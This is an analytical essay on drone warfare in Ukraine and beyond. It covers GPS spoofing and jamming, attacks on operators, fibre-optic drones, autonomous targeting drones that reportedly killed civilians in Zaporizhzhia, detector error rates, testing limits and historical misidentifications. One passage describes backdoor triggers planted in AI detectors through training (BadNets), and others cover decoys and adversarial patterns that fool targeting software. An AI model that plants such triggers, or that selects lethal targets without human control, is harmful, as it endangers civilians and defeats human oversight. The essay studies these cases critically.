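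Spoofing can do more harm than jamming because it raises no alarm, so the operator keeps giving orders. Wilson and Donnelly point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* that false signals can reroute a drone or bring it down in a controlled crash. A jammed drone is usually just lost, whereas a spoofed one may land intact in enemy hands or strike the wrong street because its operator believes it is somewhere else. A pilot with a good camera picture can check it against landmarks, but none may be visible at night or over the sea. Spoofing is harder to carry out than jamming, though, because the attacker has to match the signals at the drone's actual position.

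The most famous alleged case is still disputed. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, near the city of Kashmar, about 225 km inside its border with Afghanistan. Early reports were that Iran had shot it down. The Iranian government announced that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it. An Iranian engineer told the press that the unit had jammed the command link to force the drone onto autopilot, then fed it false positions. President Obama acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back, while US officials attributed the loss to a malfunction. The Iranian account is technically coherent, and the attack it describes would exploit the weakness of a "return home" rule. But the capture does not prove that account, since a drone that had lost its link through a fault could also have come down in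 Iran.

Six months later, a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated spoofing openly at White Sands in New Mexico by transmitting false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering on autopilot. The drone's software calculated that it was rising and sent it towards the ground, until a safety pilot took over by hand. The test's results are undisputed, but there is disagreement about how far they apply to other drones. The drone relied on civil GPS, whose format is public, while American military receivers can use an encrypted signal that the team did not try to forge. However, an attacker can rebroadcast recorded signals without breaking the encryption, and Iran says this was among its methods.

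An opponent can also eavesdrop on a link without disrupting it. In December 2009, American officials confirmed that insurgents in Iraq had captured live video from Predator drones. The insurgents used SkyGrabber, a program that cost about $26 and was designed to capture satellite downloads. It worked because the video feeds were unencrypted. Officials said they had no evidence that the insurgents had taken control of a drone. It is unclear how much the video helped them, but people who can see a drone's video can tell when they are being watched and move.

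Intercepting drone video has since become routine. Watling describes electronic warfare units in Ukraine that intercept video from enemy drones to find out what the drones are about to attack and organise countermeasures. Ukrainian operators he interviewed still generally prefer analogue video for FPV drones.

### What the loss figures from Ukraine measure

The most frequently quoted figure for drones lost to jamming is 10,000 a month. It comes from a May 2023 RUSI report, which also estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. The Week's *Russia taking out 10,000 Ukraine UAVs a month* (2023) attributes the losses to these systems and adds that they usually stood about 7 km behind the front line. Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is losing 10,000 drones per month* attributes the losses to both electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons. The evidence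 for the figure is also thin, as UAS Vision notes that it came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers and that the report did not break it down by drone model.

It is also badly out of date. By November 2025 Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day on average, or about 270,000 a month, according to The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025). Most strike drones destroy themselves when they succeed, so the number lost is no longer much use for measuring jamming. The share that reach their targets would be a better measure. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports this share from a later RUSI study, but for long-range drones, and the failures include drones that air defences shot down.

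Watling concluded in October 2025 that electronic warfare can effectively deny part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPV drones. When Ukrainian troops launch an assault, they jam so heavily that their own drones become hard to use, and commanders turn to unguided artillery instead. A drone force that performs well on most days can therefore be unavailable during an assault, which a monthly average would hide.

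### Hunting the operator

The command link also reveals the position of whoever transmits on it. Two receivers that each measure the direction of a transmission can locate the transmitter where the two lines cross. Raising power, the obvious response to jamming, makes this easier. If the operator in the earlier example goes from 1 watt to 10, her signal is still 20 dB weaker than the jammer's, but in free space an enemy receiver can detect it from about three times as far away.

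Russia has built an organisation around this weakness. Its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies in August 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), the centre develops and tests drones, trains crews and sends combat detachments to priority sectors, where they typically attack drone teams and supply routes well behind the front. A standard detachment has an authorised strength of 474, including two radar teams, two electronic warfare teams and two radio reconnaissance teams. RFE/RL reports that radio reconnaissance helps Rubicon find both drones and their pilots. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said the unit targets pilots because they are much harder to replace than drones.

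Drone pilots make good targets because they have to stay in one place while flying. Reconnaissance teams are hardly more mobile, since Watling found that their equipment weighs up to 1.5 tonnes. Ukrainian planners list Russian pilots and launch points among the first things to find before an attack.

The most alarming statistic is that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. The Cipher Brief and Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026) both repeat it, the latter without the "up to". Neither names the brigade or gives the number of operators, and both accounts may well come from the same report. The figure is better evidence that such losses can happen than that they are typical.

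Rubicon's own figures should also be treated with caution. It claims to have hit 5.7 times as many targets in March 2026 as in March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press. Over roughly the same period, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's estimate of its size rose from 1,450 people to about 5,000, so even if the claim is true, hits per person rose by about two-thirds. The institute also found that the expansion had lowered recruitment standards. It judged that Rubicon had made it harder for Ukrainian brigades to hold the line but had not enabled a breakthrough.

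Attacks on operators make drones less effective even when the operators survive. Watling found that attacks had forced FPV pilots further back, which shortens their reach into enemy territory, and that most of their kills now occur within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions. Moving back also lengthens ds in the formula, so a pilot who retreats from 5 km to 10 km gives the jammer a further 6 dB advantage.

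When an operator dies, her drone stops receiving commands, as it would if it were jammed. But an operator whose drone is jammed can launch another or try a different channel. Designers who program a drone to wait for the link to return are assuming that someone is still there to control it.

### Fibre-optic drones

Fibre-optic drones are the strongest evidence against the case for hybrid governance. Each drone unwinds a thin glass cable from a spool as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video, so a jammer has no radio link to attack. The picture stays sharp, even behind hills and close to the ground, where radio fades. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes fibre-optic drones that sit beside supply roads until a target approaches.

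Fibre-optic drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, explains that the Ukrainians depended on a single supply route, which Russian fibre-optic drones helped make unusable. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. It is hard to tell how much the cable itself contributed, because some of Sutea's evidence comes from strike videos that Russian bloggers chose to publish, and because Rubicon's detachments were also fighting there. Both armies nevertheless decided that the drones were worth buying in greater numbers.

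The main drawback of fibre-optic control is weight, which grows with range. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km and a spool weight of more than a kilogram. The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026) puts the canister at up to 5 kg, which reduces the explosive payload, and adds that such drones are easier to see and harder to manoeuvre. Cables of up to 50 km exist, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia has reportedly improved the range of its jam-proof optical drones* relays an unconfirmed claim of more than 40 miles (about 64 km).

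The cable can also snag or break. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press (*China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear*, 2025) that to reach longer distances, drones have to fly low and straight so the cable doesn't sag or catch on obstacles. In winter, frost can make the cable glint. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped* also lists lower speed and sensitivity to extreme weather as drawbacks. A kink or uneven winding during manufacturing ruins the spool. The commander of one Ukrainian crew told Ukrainska Pravda that his vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

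These problems help explain why radio is still in use. In January 2026 a Ukrainian official told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic models made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front, even though Ukraine's former defence minister said 352,000 had been delivered since July 2025. Short supply is part of the reason, since crews want more than they can get. The cable is also of little use to drones that fly hundreds of kilometres.

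Within its range, though, the cable seriously weakens the technical claim that divided authority is more dependable than a remote human alone. If the enemy relies mainly on jamming, a fibre-optic drone attacking a vehicle 15 km away gains little from permission to act without its operator, and may do worse with it. A Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use automatic tracking for the final approach if they could keep the video feed, because tracking is much less effective against most targets. He was describing one kind of terminal guidance in 2025, and better software could change his mind, but he had strong reasons to want the tracking to work.

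The cable also reduces the disadvantage of requiring human approval for every strike. If drones must abort when they lose contact, an opponent can no longer stop them by jamming and has to cut the fibre or shoot the drone. An army that fights mostly at short range and can get enough good spools might accept the drawbacks of keeping a person in charge of each attack.

The cable protects the pilot less than it protects the link. Watling found that opponents can detect and strike the pilots of fibre-optic drones too, although the soldier who spoke to Euromaidan Press said that these drones can't be tracked. The pilot has to be within a cable's length of the target, so a defender knows roughly where to look.

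## How onboard software fails when no person is in contact

A drone that flies without a link gives an opponent nothing to jam and no transmission to trace back to the pilot. The crew can launch it, leave, and let the software find a target. Russia appears to have tried this over the city of Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 2026.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July, about six small Russian drones flew into the city without transmitting any radio signals. Their crews had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One drone missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their injuries. These later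 deaths may explain why Ukraine's state news agency, cited by Outlook India, at first counted two dead and nine injured.

The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence. The drones, a cheap type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so the specialists could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code, which they said showed what kinds of target it would attack. They believe the drone was aiming for the station's propane tanks.

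Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the drone could have been following a programmed route, so the missing antennas prove little by themselves. The code is much better evidence, but the people who interpreted it work for one side in the war. The two drones that reporters examined had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she added that this depends on the findings holding up.

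Accounts also differ on what the operators chose. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that they directed the drone towards a specific petrol station. Hindustan Times reports this too, but also says that the operators sent it to an area without designating a target. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame combines the two accounts in Salon, saying that the station was the target area and the software picked the aim point.

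All three versions could describe the same launch, because a crew can enter a station's coordinates without marking any object there. The important difference is how far from those coordinates the software could search. If the limit was 50 metres, people chose the station and left the software to choose a tank there. If it was 5 km, the software could have attacked any propane tank in that part of the city. The limit is probably stored in the drone's mission settings, so investigators with an intact module may be able to find it.

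The software is responsible for only part of what went wrong. People decided to attack a petrol station and chose which objects the software would learn to recognise. Rzeczpospolita reports that local services described attacks on fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. The drone then missed, and it had no way to react to the people by the wall. A pilot watching live video might also have missed, but he could have seen them and chosen to turn away.

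### The V2U

Russia had already been testing a more ambitious drone, the V2U, for over a year. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said it could search for and select targets by itself. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, adds that it has the same Nvidia module and a single satellite navigation receiver, and probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs. The early version had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let an operator control it through Ukraine's mobile network, so its crew could choose when it flew autonomously. Versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had this equipment, according to the Salon article.

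V2Us fly in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). They recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings, so they can coordinate without radio.

The most worrying report about the V2U drones comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist. He wrote that on 24 May 2025, seven of them formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then reportedly dived at cars and people in the marketplace. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, which relays his account, finds the autonomous targeting hard to assess because it is unclear what the drones have learned to attack. The software may have mistaken the market for a military gathering, or its makers may have wanted it to attack crowds of vehicles. An operator could also have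 used the mobile link to select the market as a target.

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded in April that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and was continuing to do so despite civilian casualties. She inferred this from which parts Ukrainian analysts did and did not find, and from how the drones behaved. "Likely" seems right, since a drone following a programmed route or controlled through a hidden link could also appear, to people on the ground, to be selecting targets. Her finding of earlier civilian casualties seems to conflict with the claim that Zaporizhzhia was the first case, although casualties include the wounded and the evidence from Zaporizhzhia is more detailed.

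### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a drone's software recognises 95 percent of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones as military. In a district with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will flag about 9.5 of the military vehicles (0.95 × 10) and 20 of the civilian ones (0.02 × 1,000). About two in three of its flags are wrong, so a drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags will usually hit a civilian one.

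The same detector gives very different results elsewhere:

| What the drone flies over | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military and 10 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 military and 100 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| 1 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles | 0.95 | 20 | 95% |

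An advertised detection rate of 95 percent gives a commander almost no information about the last column. Raising detection to 100 percent would hardly help, because in the district with 1,000 civilian vehicles the software would still raise 20 wrong flags alongside 10 correct ones. To get the share of wrong flags there down to one in twenty, the maker would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2 percent to 0.05 percent. Designers can lower that rate by requiring a closer match before the software flags anything, but it will then miss more real targets.

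An operator who checks each flag on her screen can reject many of the 20. Without a link, the detector's mistakes become attacks.

The 2 percent figure is also optimistic for this war. Calibre Defence thinks software can easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look so unlike anything else near the front. But both armies drive many of their soldiers to the front in ordinary civilian vehicles, and a drone would struggle to tell these from a farmer's van unless it saw soldiers in uniform get in.

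### Unfamiliar scenes

A detector of this kind learns from thousands of labelled pictures, and its error rates apply to scenes that resemble them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the New York Times that the Molniya's software was trained in virtual reality, according to Rzeczpospolita. Simulated pictures are easy to produce and can show a propane tank from every angle, but they may leave out the rust, shadows, snow and smoke found in real scenes.

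A drone can also get lost in unfamiliar scenes. Calibre Defence warns that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. If shelling has flattened a village since the drone's stored photographs were taken, the drone may fail to match its camera view to the photographs, or may match it to the wrong village.

A change of viewpoint can badly affect target recognition. Defense One reported in 2021 that the US Air Force had trained software to find a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles viewed from nearly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the software was confident it was right 90 percent of the time but was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. Newer software is much better, so the figures are out of date. But for a drone without a link, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is a more serious problem than low accuracy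 alone. Designers might want the drone to abort whenever it is unsure, but this safeguard fails if the software is confident and wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure.

### Decoys and disguises

An opponent can create unfamiliar scenes on purpose. Armies were using inflatable tanks and camouflage nets long before AI, and these also fool people, but people and software fail on different things. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how US Marines spent several days walking around a robot so that its software could learn to detect people, and then tried to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have spotted the pair under the box at once, because the box was moving and they were giggling.

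Decoys also reduce the share of flags that are correct. If an opponent puts 30 of them among the 1,000 civilian vehicles and they fool the software half the time, it makes 15 more wrong flags, and only about one flag in five is then correct. The decoys do not need to be very convincing, since each one that fools the software can use up a drone.

Researchers have also designed patterns that look meaningless to a person but cause a detector to miss an object or take it for something else. Many of these patterns worked well in the laboratory and less well outdoors, where distance, angle and light keep changing. But an opponent who has a copy of the software can keep testing patterns until one works, and can get that copy from a drone that crashes intact. The Ukrainian specialists who opened the Nvidia modules could see which objects the Molniya was built to detect. The Slovenian news report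 *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* describes how residents of Zaporizhzhia now hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks to hide their shape from drone cameras. It is unclear whether the sheets work, but they cost very little.

### Altered software

An attacker can also compromise the software before launch. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that someone who controls a detector's training can plant a hidden trigger. The researchers' road-sign software mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. Tests on ordinary pictures would not have exposed the change, because the software performed normally on them. Part of the effect survived when the researchers retrained the software for another task.

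Nobody has shown that an opponent tampered with the components or AI model of a drone in Ukraine, but the opportunities are easy to see because drone makers rely on components and models made by others. Bondar examined records of 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Russia obtains many of these parts indirectly, and it adapts foreign AI models whose training it did not control. A remote operator might notice that her drone behaves oddly whenever a certain object appears, but a drone without a link has to detect the fault with the same computer that the attacker altered.

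### Orders that are out of date

A drone without contact carries out the last orders it received. The electric V2U drone can fly about 80 km, which takes an hour at an assumed speed of 80 km/h. In that time, friendly troops may enter the target village, the two sides may agree to a local truce to collect the dead, or the enemy may move out and let families return.

The attacks on Zaporizhzhia came in waves, according to Meduza. If a first wave hits a petrol station, fire engines and ambulances will be there when the next one arrives. The propane tanks will still match what the software was trained to recognize. Anyone watching the video would know that the situation had changed, and the law of war would require a commander to take that into account.

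Time limits reduce the risk of a drone acting on outdated orders. A drone that must strike within ten minutes or abort, for example, cannot act on orders an hour old. But a short limit also means a short range, which removes much of the reason for flying without a communications link.

### What a camera cannot show

In May 2023 a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin, alone in a trench near Bakhmut, used gestures to beg a Ukrainian drone not to kill him. The Wall Street Journal reported that the crew watching the video decided to spare him. They dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines.

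A detector would have correctly identified a man in Russian uniform with high confidence, but whether he was surrendering depended on what he meant by his gestures. Designers could train software to recognise raised hands, which would save some people. But a wounded man may be unable to raise his hands, and soldiers could raise theirs whenever they heard a drone and then carry on fighting, so the software would have to judge intentions, as the crew did.

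According to the Slovenian report, Austrian colonel Markus Reisner doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Mercy matters morally, but the law bans attacking people who have surrendered whether or not the attacker feels mercy.

Vehicles pose fewer such problems than people, since a tank can't surrender without its crew. But a pickup truck looks the same from above whether it is carrying ammunition or a family. Someone who watched it leave an ammunition store an hour earlier may know which, but a drone that has just arrived doesn't have that information.

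### What a clean test record proves

Testing should show how often such failures occur, but rare failures require many tests. If a drone fails on a fraction p of its flights, the chance that it completes n test flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test produces no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

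After 300 flights without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/300, or 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 flights are too few to show that. An air force that wants to demonstrate fewer than one failure in 10,000 flights needs 30,000 in a row without one. Each attack also destroys the drone, and strictly speaking, the count must restart with each new version of the software.

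The rule works only if the test flights are a fair sample of later flights, and an opponent makes sure they are not. If one kind of decoy always fools the drone but appears by chance on only one flight in 1,000, the drone has about a 74 percent chance of passing all 300 tests. An opponent who discovers that the decoy works can put it beside every road, which raises the failure rate from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent. More test flights on the same range would not have helped much. Testers need a team that tries to fool the drone and has as much time and imagination as the opponent.

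Sending more drones does not protect against a flaw in the software they share. Suppose a force sends twenty drones on a raid, each with a 5 percent chance of attacking the wrong thing. If their errors are independent, an average of one drone per raid will do so. Five or more will go wrong together about once in 400 raids, and all twenty practically never will. But if the errors come from a single flaw in their shared software, and one raid in twenty triggers it, all twenty drones will go wrong together on that raid.

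The average is one error per raid in both cases, so a summary of test results could show the same figure. But a commander can plan for one stray drone in twenty, while twenty drones diving at the same market would be a massacre. Human pilots also share habits and training, and a good decoy may fool several out of twenty. Still, all twenty are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same minute, and the first to notice it can warn the rest.

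### Drone boats off California

Tests in 2025 showed that autonomous craft can fail without enemy action. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy exercise off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat struck the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain fell into the sea and was rescued.

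Reuters attributed these accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Each part may have worked well on its own, so certifying a detector separately from the drone that carries it could miss this kind of failure.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats using software from the defence company Anduril had stopped responding to commands and sat idle during a Navy exercise that May. The boats stopped as a safety measure, but stopping is not always safe, because boats drifting in the dark are a danger to other vessels. Sailors had to tow them in. Anduril replied that failures like these are a normal part of development. That is reasonable, since tests are meant to find faults, and a few bad days don't show how the boats will perform after repairs.

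Ukraine has had far more success at sea with simpler naval drones. They have been operated mostly by remote control and have sunk or damaged several Russian warships.

### How far full autonomy has come

Claims that machines have begun to choose their own human targets date to at least 2021, when a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop such drones but said they had not yet succeeded.

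By the summer of 2026 the evidence for at least limited use of autonomous targeting was much stronger. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya drone with just a camera and a computer, a combination he had previously seen only on the V2U. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* adds his assessment that both sides were in the early stages of combat-testing autonomous target selection. According to Salon, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that his country had used a drone that chose its own targets in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the July deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

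Russia still uses these drones in small numbers. Ukrainian units around Zaporizhzhia estimated that it launched up to ten AI-equipped Molniyas a day, according to an interceptor manufacturer's statement published by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. Beskrestnov put V2U flights at 30 to 50 a day in May 2025. By comparison, Ukraine alone was using about 9,000 drones a day that November. The manufacturer also announced the first interceptions of the new Molniyas, which it had an obvious commercial interest in publicising. It said the drones were hard to detect because they fly autonomously.

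Bondar calls the result "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy. A drone can reach a place and pick out an object there, but people still choose the campaign, the area and the kinds of target. Defense Daily reports her view that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention has not yet met its promise. McAuliffe argues in Salon that fully autonomous drones do not yet exist in large numbers, though she considers hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

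These assessments conflict less than their headlines suggest. There is fairly good evidence that software has picked targets in combat, but very little evidence of how often it picked the right ones. Russia has little reason to publish its error rate, and Ukraine mostly sees the drones that arrived. The investigators describe one discouraging case, in which a drone missed the tanks it was targeting and hit an apartment building.

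### The case that machines could do better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks it is unfair to compare robots with an ideal human. He argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. It has no fear, anger, fatigue or desire for revenge, and it doesn't ignore new information because it conflicts with an earlier conclusion.

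In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported having mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily. More than a third thought torture acceptable if it would save a comrade. People who defend human control often underestimate how badly frightened or vengeful people behave.

A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately killed civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region. The operators could see whom they were attacking on live video, so the killings did not happen because software misjudged the context. Software that blocked attacks on unarmed people would have saved lives there.

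Arkin's robot behaves well because its designers give it strict rules, including an "ethical governor" that blocks attacks the rules forbid. But the attacking army would have to want to install this software. An army that sends pilots to attack civilians can also train its software to look for petrol stations to attack. A robot feels no anger, but it also has no conscience to stop it from obeying a criminal order.

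Some of the advantages Arkin claims for robots are weaker when the alternative is a remote pilot rather than a soldier at a checkpoint. The people on the pilot's screen can't endanger her, so she can also wait, but a small attack drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts. Arkin also limits his claim more than his critics sometimes admit. He does not expect robots to behave perfectly, he proposes them for narrow missions rather than general soldiering, and he has supported a moratorium until the technology can meet the standard.

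Within those limits, the argument is hard to dismiss. Tests could show whether a machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than a person in a given setting, and there is no reason to assume that people will always do better. The best evidence for Arkin's argument comes from machines much older than the V2U.

### Guns that fire on their own

The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles in the last mile or so of their flight, since 1980. In automatic mode, it searches for objects, tracks them, determines whether they are threats and fires, though a sailor can stop it. A missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so requiring permission for each shot could be fatal.

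In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

Phalanx works because its surroundings resemble the top row of the table. Very few civilian objects fly low and fast towards a warship. Its sensors measure speed and direction, which are more reliable signs of an attack than shape, and a missile that slowed down to pass for an airliner would be easier to hit. The gun has a short range and stays on the ship, and the crew can switch it off in port. If an army could confine a drone to conditions this narrow, the case for a live link would be much weaker, but conditions in a city with a petrol station are very different.

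On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for it during an exercise in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected and survived. Some accounts attribute the accident to the Phalanx locking on to the aircraft, or following the tow cable up to it. The investigation found that the officer in charge ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within range. Both explanations can be true, because a gun that can't distinguish the towing aircraft from the target is safe only if someone holds fire until the aircraft is out of range.

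The Lohatla accident was far deadlier. On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun at a South African army training ground swung to the side while firing and killed nine soldiers at the neighbouring guns. Early press reports suspected a computer fault, and writers on autonomous weapons still cite the case as an example of a robot out of control. The military's inquiry blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. If the inquiry was right, the accident is poor evidence about targeting software but better evidence about the danger of speed, because the soldiers in the line of fire had no time to stop the gun, whatever made it turn.

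## What people get wrong as operators and as supervisors

An operator can attack the wrong target even when her link works perfectly. If she controls one drone directly, she may misread what she sees. If she supervises many machines that mostly run themselves, she may approve a misreading made by software or colleagues.

### Misidentification with working equipment

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack and shot it down with two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, bound for Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. According to ADST (2014), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, the airliner did not answer several radio challenges. But its transponder,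 a device that replies to radar with an identifying code, was sending the correct civilian code.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the flight accurately. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation with what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. Crowe said the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 mph, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, at no more than 475 mph, inside the corridor.

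Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, thought stress, fixation on one task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the downing. A sailor reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly because his equipment was still set to the range of the airport and picked up another aircraft there. His colleagues then expected a fighter, and one reported that the aircraft was descending while the altitude figures were rising. The missile launch came only about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

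A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the frigate's crew identified it as non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. A simple program that compared each altitude reading with the last would also have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The case therefore supports Arkin's argument that people ignore new information when it conflicts with an earlier conclusion.

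The American drone crew that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had much longer to decide. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence pointed to a second attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. The strike team followed one for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile hit the car in his family's courtyard.

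The air force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the same data and intelligence the team had used. He found no crime or individual negligence but "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He also blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a belief and discount what doesn't. White Corollas are so common in Kabul that finding one was weak evidence, but once the team believed it had the right car, ordinary errands looked like preparations for an attack.

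CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch. An operator is there to catch this kind of late change, yet a whole team watching live video missed it. In Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said explains that he had weeks to study data that the team had to digest in hours.

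It is harder to establish how typical the strike was. Said repeatedly advised against drawing conclusions from it about drone strikes in general, because the team was working fast and under serious threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that there is a problem with the basic methods of drone targeting. The Intercept (2021) goes further and says the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". The circumstances were unusual, but outsiders can't check whether the errors were too, because the Pentagon classified the full report.

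### How many machines one person can run

The Kabul team had many people watching one car. Armed forces would like to reverse that ratio, with one person running many drones. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), called the number of machines that one person can run fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long a person needs to check it and give it new instructions:

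fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to three others (60 / 20) while the first flies. One operator can therefore handle four drones.

Jamming shortens neglect time. A drone that has lost its satellite position drifts and needs correcting sooner, and an unreliable link may force the operator to repeat a command. Poor video also lengthens interaction time, because she needs longer to understand what she is looking at. The following figures are illustrative:

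| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links work | 60 s | 20 s | 4 |
| Drones drift without satellite navigation | 20 s | 20 s | 2 |
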